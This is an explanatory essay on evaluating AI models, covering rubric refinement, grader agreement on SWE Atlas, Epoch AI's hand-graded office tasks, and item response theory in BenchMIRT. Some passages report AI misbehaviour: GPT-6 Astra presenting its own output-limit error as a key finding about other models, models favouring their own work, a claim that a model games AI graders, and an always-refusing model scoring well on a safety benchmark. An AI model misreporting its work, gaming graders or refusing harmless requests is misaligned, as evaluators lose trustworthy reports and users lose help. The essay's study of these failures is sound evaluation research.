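On the full benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash did no better when it refined its own criteria. It chose correctly 58.0% of the time with the criteria it first generated, and 58.6% and then 58.2% as it refined them. With just two randomly picked human-written criteria per request, it reached 75.4%. Criteria written early can also work well. Participants in the EvalGen study found many of their criteria only while grading, but RubricBench's annotators wrote theirs from the requests alone, and people using them chose correctly 92% of the time.

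### When automatic refinement works

Two other studies found that models can improve a rubric. Harada, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise*, gave a model 200 essays that people had already scored. In each of ten rounds, the model graded ten essays, compared its scores and reasons with the human scores, and proposed a new rubric. The researchers kept the new rubric only if it improved agreement on 100 essays they had set aside, and they measured the final result on a separate test set.

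Refining the rubric helped four of the five models on one collection of essays and two of the five on another. In one set of results, the starting rubric told the model only to rate the content from 1 to 6. Refining it raised agreement with the human scores on the first collection from 0.17 to 0.48, measured by a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more heavily. The official, detailed rubric reached 0.26 without refinement. Agreement was already higher on the second collection, and refining the official rubric lowered it slightly, from 0.58 to 0.56.

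Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, had no human scores to learn from. They took answers from a strong model, GPT-5.1, and a much weaker one, Llama 3.1 8B, on the assumption that the strong model's answers were usually better. For each criterion they calculated

edge = strong model's pass rate − weak model's pass rate.

Rubricon drafts five rubrics and keeps the one with the highest average edge. It then looks for missing criteria, partly by having a model write bad answers that the rubric might let through. Finally, it removes any criterion that has an edge below −0.10 or that an evasive answer could satisfy.

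To test the result, the researchers ranked new answers from eight models twice, once with the generated rubric and once with an expert-written one. The correlation between the two rankings, averaged over four benchmarks, rose from 0.364 before refinement to 0.408 after one round and 0.428 after two. The best competing method reached 0.393. Some of the answers came from models newer than the one that wrote the rubrics, which makes the test more convincing.

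This is real progress without human verdicts, but a correlation of 0.428 still leaves a lot of disagreement with the experts. On RubricBench, Rubricon picked the preferred answer 59.8% of the time, practically the same as a coding agent writing rubrics its own way (59.3%), even though the researchers counted only pairs with clearly different scores. The researchers recommend that experts always review the generated rubrics. For two of the four benchmarks, the method also had experts' reasoning or sample answers, so it had some human help.

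The results differ largely because the rewrites were based on different information. The studies use different measures, so only the direction of the changes is comparable.

| Study | What guided the rewriting | Match with people |
|---|---|---|
| Harada and colleagues | 200 human scores | Usually rose on one collection, less often on the other |
| Tkachenko and colleagues | Answers from a strong and a weak model | Rose |
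| Han and Kim | Disagreement among AI graders | No detectable change |
| Dev and colleagues (DSPy) | Answers written and graded by models | Often fell |
| Zhang and colleagues (refinement) | The model's own review | Hardly changed |

Human scores show which reading of a criterion people intended. Knowing that one model is stronger than another is a rougher guide, but it still comes from outside the grader. Disagreement among graders shows that a criterion has several readings, but not which one was intended. The starting rubric also matters, since a one-line rubric has far more room to improve than an official one.

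Rubricon's guide fails on criteria that the stronger model meets less often than the weaker one. On HelpBench, GPT 5.0 had the highest overall score but met 82% of the positive delivery criteria, such as putting the most important information first, while Qwen 3 had the lowest overall score and met 92%. A criterion with that edge of −0.10 would be right at the threshold for removal, although the specialists thought it worth including. Using human scores instead also has a drawback, because a rubric fitted to them will also reflect the scorers' habits.

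### A grader that agrees with itself

An automated grader can give the same verdicts every time and still be wrong. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) measured both how consistent its grader was and how well it agreed with people. The benchmark, from Scale AI, has 284 tasks in which coding agents answer questions about software, write tests or reorganise code. Claude Opus 4.5 grades the work against criteria written by software engineers.

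Opus 4.5 graded the same 30 answers five times and gave the same verdict all five times on 99.2% of the 510 criteria. The average kappa between pairs of runs was 0.983. On a separate sample of 200 verdicts, its kappa with human graders was 0.88.

If "met" and "not met" were about equally common, a kappa of 0.88 means that the grader disagreed with people on 6% of verdicts, or 12 out of 200. Fewer than 1% of its verdicts changed between runs. Most of these disagreements would therefore recur on every run, so taking the majority verdict from five runs would remove hardly any of them.

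Six per cent sounds small, but an answer on SWE Atlas passes only if it meets every mandatory criterion, and the questions about software have 10.5 criteria on average. If the grader wrongly failed 6% of the criteria that an answer met, independently of one another, an answer that met all ten of its criteria would pass with a probability of

0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.54.

The real loss is probably smaller, because errors tend to cluster on a few unclear criteria and some of the 12 differences may be the people's mistakes. Neither Raghavendra and colleagues nor PaperBench reports how often two people agreed, so it is hard to say how much better a grader could do.

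They also chose Opus 4.5 because it had the highest agreement with people on these 200 verdicts. GPT-5 had a kappa of 0.84, a difference of only about four verdicts, so it might have come first on another sample. Reporting a grader's agreement on the same sample used to choose it makes the grader look slightly better than it is, for the same reason that choosing the best of ten wordings does.

### Keeping the human sample up to date

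The human verdicts on SWE Atlas cover answers by Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, but the benchmark ranks newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. HelpBench's specialists graded answers from six models, while the benchmark reports scores for 18, several of them newer. In both cases, nobody has checked whether the grader is as accurate on the newer models, which may make subtler mistakes or write in a style the grader favours.

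People therefore have to keep grading a sample of outputs, even when a model does the rest. How much of it an evaluator must renew depends on what has changed:

- When she rewords a criterion, people have to judge it again, because they may read the new wording differently too.
- When she replaces the grader, or its provider updates it, she can run the new version on outputs that people have already judged. If she then rewords criteria to suit it, she needs fresh verdicts for the final check. Raghavendra and colleagues advise fixing the grader's version and comparing only scores that come from the same one.
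- When she adds a model to the benchmark, she needs human verdicts on some of that model's outputs. Otherwise she won't notice if the grader is more lenient with it than with the others.

As with any revision of criteria, she should keep part of the sample for the final check, and the people who grade it shouldn't see the automated verdicts beforehand. Having two people judge each output separately also shows how much agreement she can reasonably expect from the automated grader.

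A sample of 200 verdicts is enough to estimate overall agreement to within a few percentage points, but too small to measure precisely how well a grader detects a rare verdict. If people mark 10% of the criteria as not met, the sample will contain only 20 failures. A grader that catches 16 of them could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%. Adding outputs that are likely to fail, such as those from weaker models, makes that estimate more precise, as long as the grader's accuracy is reported separately for passes and failures. At five minutes a verdict, 200 verdicts from each of two people take about 33 hours in total.

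## Telling where a model is strong or weak: Epoch AI's tasks and BenchMIRT

Even if graders judge every output correctly, the average score hides a model's weaknesses. *AI Measurement Science*, from a Stanford laboratory, points out that average accuracy reveals little about why a model succeeds, where it fails or how its abilities carry over to other work. A developer who wants to improve a model needs a profile with separate results for different kinds of work or ability.

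In 2026, Epoch AI and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, profiled models' strengths and weaknesses in very different ways. Epoch AI gave models work from its own office and graded the results by hand. Ai2 built BenchMIRT, a statistical method that infers several abilities from the questions that many models got right or wrong.

### Work from Epoch's own office

Epoch's evaluation grew out of an experiment by Anson Ho, one of its researchers, who tested AI on three of his own tasks in February 2026. The tasks in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* included rebuilding the interactive web page for an economic model and moving an article from Google Docs to Substack and Epoch's website. A task counted as done only if Ho would want to use the result in practice, and the AI failed all three. It moved part of the article but handled the footnotes badly.

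By October, Epoch had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Six models were each given about as much context as a new employee would get, along with their own workspace and Google account (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

Epoch's rubrics list what it would require of an employee, and a model's score is the share of those criteria that its output meets. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that only a score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of their outputs if a person had submitted them.

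A model that scores 65% may be less than 65% of the way to doing the job, because the criteria it meets may be the easier ones. Models could suggest promising research directions, for instance, but had trouble turning them into experiments that somebody could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. That example is much more useful than a score of 65% to someone trying to improve GPT-6 Astra.

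### A tie on the index and a gap of 17 points

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November results. Epoch again graded by hand against the standard it expects of employees, and none of the six models met it on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single number.

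The two leaders had tied on Epoch's own tasks in October. The new gap might mean that Anthropic's model improved in a month while OpenAI's did not, but only if Epoch kept the tasks, criteria and grading strictness the same.

The November weaknesses were mostly in judgement. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a good reason not to use them as graders. However, two Claude models matched a contractor, though not an employee, at analysing a data centre.

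One possible reason for the gap is that benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, and GPT-6.2 Astra may do relatively well on those. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that the model solves extremely hard problems but is very poor at working out what the user wanted. Mowshowitz also thinks it is good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one person's impression, but Epoch could test it by giving both models the same tasks with much fuller instructions. If Mowshowitz is right, the gap should shrink.

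Another new benchmark ranks the models differently. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. They chose fields where they expect the best models to matter most, and they criticise GDPval for choosing its fields by share of the economy. The ranking therefore depends partly on which fields the evaluators consider important.

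The evidence is more consistent on a narrower point, GPT Astra's weakness in software engineering. Kan and colleagues call GPT-6.2 Astra bad at it, even though the model leads overall. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found a similar weakness in the earlier GPT-6 Astra. On single-subject versions of Epoch's index, that model set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Finding the weakness with different tasks and in two versions of the model makes it more credible than either result would alone.

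### A few tasks and a house standard

A lead of 17 points is large, but 11 tasks are too few to measure it precisely. If the gap between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, an average over 11 tasks has a standard error of

25 / √11 ≈ 7.5 points,

and the 95% interval around a 17-point lead runs from about 0 to 34. With a standard deviation of 15 points, it would run from about 7 to 27. The five areas average just over two tasks each, so a single unusual task can decide whether a model looks weak in one of them.

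Each model also had only one attempt per task. On conventional benchmarks, Epoch AI repeats the test, with 16 runs for most models on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. It shows one standard error on either side of the mean, an interval that misses the true value about a third of the time. Repeating the office tasks would show how much a model's work varies between attempts, but not how the model would do on other tasks.

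Epoch's standard also reflects its own preferences. For a graphic design task, Claude Fable 5.1 received many examples of the house style and still produced a crowded chart, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one. Epoch's staff are the right people to decide whether Epoch could publish the chart, but their verdict is weaker evidence about graphic design in general, because another publisher might want more detail.

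Epoch could separate the two by labelling each criterion as either something any client would require or a house preference, then reporting a separate score for each type. Outside designers could check the labels. A model that fails mainly on house preferences may need better examples, whereas one that fails on general requirements is worse at the work itself.

Epoch's choice of tasks also affects what its average means. Epoch removed a basic chart task after Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and it now partly automates that step. Removing the task keeps the evaluation difficult but makes it more likely that no model will meet the standard on any remaining task. If the model had scored 100% on the removed task, putting it back would raise an 11-task average of 65% to about 68%.

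### Separating ability from difficulty

Comparing a model's scores in different areas has another problem. A model that meets 80% of the criteria for data tools and 50% for research design may be worse at research design, or the research tasks may be harder for everyone. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test takers together. Its two-parameter formula gives the probability that a model with ability θ (theta) answers a question correctly:

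P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here *b* is the question's difficulty, on the same scale as ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. *a* is the question's discrimination, which determines how steeply that chance rises with ability.

If a question has difficulty 0.5 and discrimination 1.5, then for a model of ability 1, a(θ − b) is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the probability of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.75)) ≈ 0.68. The table compares this question with an equally difficult one that discriminates less.

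| Discrimination | Model of ability 0 | Model of ability 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 32% | 68% | 36 points |
| 0.5 | 44% | 56% | 12 points |

The first question tells an evaluator much more about which model is stronger.

A program estimates these values from a table of which models answered which questions correctly. It searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make that table most likely. A question gets a high difficulty if few models answer it correctly. It gets a high discrimination if the models that answer it correctly also succeed on other questions. If stronger models do worse on a question than weaker ones, its discrimination is negative, and the evaluator should check whether the answer key is wrong.

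The method needs a lot of data. With six models and 11 tasks, the program would have to estimate 28 values (six abilities, 11 difficulties and 11 discriminations) from only 66 results. The method therefore suits large benchmarks with many past results. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) applied it to language models, giving each model a single ability value per benchmark.

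### From one ability to several

A single ability may not be enough. Briggs, in *An Introduction to Multidimensional IRT with mirt*, gives the example of a mathematics test that mixes fluent calculation, conceptual reasoning and modelling. Treating these as one ability can distort people's scores and, especially, conclusions about their progress. The multidimensional version gives each test taker several abilities. With two, a common form is

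P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d))),

where a₁ and a₂ show how strongly the question depends on each ability, and a higher *d* makes it harder.

For example, a benchmark might contain two types of question, both with *d* = 0. Questions about stereotypes depend mostly on reasoning (a₁ = 1.5, a₂ = 0.2), and harmful requests, which the model should refuse, depend mostly on safety (a₁ = 0.2, a₂ = 1.5). Two invented models then get these results:

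| | Reasoning | Safety | Stereotype questions | Harmful requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | −1 | 79% | 21% | 50% |
| Model B | −1 | 1 | 21% | 79% | 50% |

The two models have the same average score but opposite weaknesses. An evaluator who saw only a "safety" score of 50% for each might recommend the same remedy for both.

The formula also lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in the other. That is plausible when there are several ways to reach an answer, but less so when a task requires both abilities, as a research report requires sound analysis and clear writing.

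### What the safety benchmarks measured

In *BenchMIRT* (2026), Ai2 applied this approach to results from 100 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions. Six of the benchmarks are meant to measure general reasoning and the other ten safety, but Ai2 did not give the program these labels. The program found two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as general reasoning and safety, and found them again whenever Ai2 repeated the analysis from scratch.

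Ai2 then correlated the models' estimated abilities with their scores on each benchmark. The direction of a fitted dimension is arbitrary, and Ai2's safety scale seems to give safer models lower values. The last column below therefore gives only the size of the correlation.

| Benchmark | Usual purpose | Correlation with reasoning | Size of correlation with safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Reasoning | 0.97 | 0.21 |
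| HarmBench | Safety | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | Safety | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | Safety | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | Safety | −0.89 | 0.21 |

Most benchmarks measured roughly what people use them for, but BBQ, which is used to test whether models rely on social stereotypes, mostly measured reasoning. In one question, a grandson and grandfather are trying to book an Uber, and the model has to keep track of who is who and answer from the evidence instead of from assumptions about age. Models' estimated reasoning ability accounts for about 72% (0.85²) of the variation in their BBQ scores, and their estimated safety ability accounts for less than 1%. A developer who responded to a low BBQ score with more safety training might be addressing the wrong weakness.

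WMDP measures dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A model scores well if it refuses to provide that knowledge or doesn't have it. Models with stronger reasoning got lower scores, which makes sense if the aim is to find models that could help someone cause harm. But a weak model can score well without any safety training.

A benchmark can also combine different kinds of question. HarmBench's requests for help with phishing or malware depend mostly on safety, but its requests for copyrighted song lyrics depend on it much less. WildJailbreak has 2,250 prompts, including 250 harmless ones that a model should answer, and these depend more on reasoning. If every prompt counts equally, a model that refused everything would score 89% (2,000 / 2,250) despite being useless.

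The analysis used six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks, so it isn't surprising that it produced a reasoning dimension and a safety dimension. Ai2 accepts that another selection could produce others. Repeating the analysis on the same data shows that the calculation is stable, but it doesn't show that these are the two most important abilities a model has. All the models date from March 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may understand nearly every BBQ question, so the remaining differences between them could reflect bias after all.

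BenchMIRT predicted results on individual questions better than a simpler method that used the model's average on the benchmark. For answers it hadn't been given, it correctly predicted whether the model got the question right 79% of the time, compared with 70% for the simpler method. But the plain average was slightly better at ranking models by their results on unseen questions, so the extra statistics don't help an evaluator who only wants a ranking.

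Ai2 also found that the most informative 10% of the questions gave nearly the same picture of the two abilities as the full set. It chose those questions using results from the same benchmarks, so the finding needs testing on new models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a separate study of 192 models and more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks, reports predicting performance from only 1% to 3% of the questions. That is roughly 50 to 150 questions, which may be enough to estimate overall ability but would leave few for each narrower kind of weakness. Ai2 warns that someone could also use the same estimates to remove the most informative safety questions and let an unsafe model pass.

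### Categories that look weak by chance

Any profile, however the evaluator obtains it, divides the data into smaller pieces. If a model truly passes a proportion *p* of a certain kind of task, its score on *n* randomly chosen tasks has a standard error of

√(p × (1 − p) / n).

At a true score of 50%, the standard error is about 9 points with 30 tasks and 22 points with 5. GDPx has about 19 tasks per field, so the standard error for each field is nearly 12 points at that score. These figures assume that every verdict is correct.

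The more categories an evaluator examines, the more likely it is that one will look weak by chance. The next table shows what to expect from a model whose true score is 50% in each of a benchmark's ten categories.

| Tasks per category | Standard error | Lowest of ten scores, on average | Highest of ten scores, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 points | 17% | 83% |
| 30 | 9 points | 36% | 64% |
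| 100 | 5 points | 42% | 58% |

With 30 tasks per category, the model will typically appear to have one weakness at 36% and one strength at 64%, although it has neither. Looking for extremes is even more misleading on a benchmark arranged like GDPval, with 44 occupations and five tasks in each. The same model would have a 75% chance of failing all five tasks in at least one occupation.

Statisticians deal with this by moving each category's score towards the overall average, by an amount that depends on how noisy the score is. The proportion of the difference to keep is

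(true spread)² / ((true spread)² + (standard error)²),

where the true spread is the standard deviation of the model's real abilities across categories. If that spread is 5 points, a category with 30 tasks keeps about 23% of its difference from the average, so the best estimate for the "weakness" at 36% is about 47%. If the spread is 15 points, the category keeps 73%, and the estimate is 40%. The evaluator has to estimate the spread from the data, which is difficult with few categories, but even a rough adjustment is better than treating 36% as the truth.

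Neither this adjustment nor extra tasks will remove a grader's consistent errors, such as marking down one model's prose style in every written report.

### From a suspected weakness to a test

Hand grading is most useful for finding a possible cause. The output-limit example shows an error that someone can look for again. OpenAI similarly found missing files by sorting the GDPval graders' explanations. But one striking mistake can make a rare fault seem typical. An explanation deserves more confidence if graders who haven't discussed the outputs find the same fault on several unrelated tasks.

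Statistical profiles are better for checking whether a pattern recurs. They deserve confidence when the pattern also appears in questions and models that weren't used to find it. BenchMIRT's 79% is partial evidence of this kind, since the program wasn't given the answers it predicted. That result doesn't establish why a model fails, though, because a correlation can have several causes. For example, developers who train their models to reason well may also put more effort into reducing bias, which would make BBQ scores rise with reasoning ability even if the questions were easy to understand.

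New tasks can test the suspected cause directly. For GPT-6 Astra's mistake, an evaluator could write 40 small experiments with a planted fault, such as a low output limit or duplicated data, and 40 similar ones without a fault, then ask the model what each experiment's results show. She needs the sound experiments because a model that reported a fault every time would catch all the planted ones. If the model identifies 12 of the 40 faults and raises 2 false alarms, its detection rate is 30%, with a 95% interval from about 18% to 45%, so she can say with some confidence that it misses more than half of such faults. Running other models on the same experiments would show whether they share the weakness.

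For BBQ, she could rewrite each question so that it needs the same reading and reasoning but involves no stereotype. The grandson and grandfather might become two colleagues of the same age. A model that fails both versions probably has trouble following the question. If a model answers the new version correctly but still assumes in the original that the grandfather can't use the app, its low score reflects bias.
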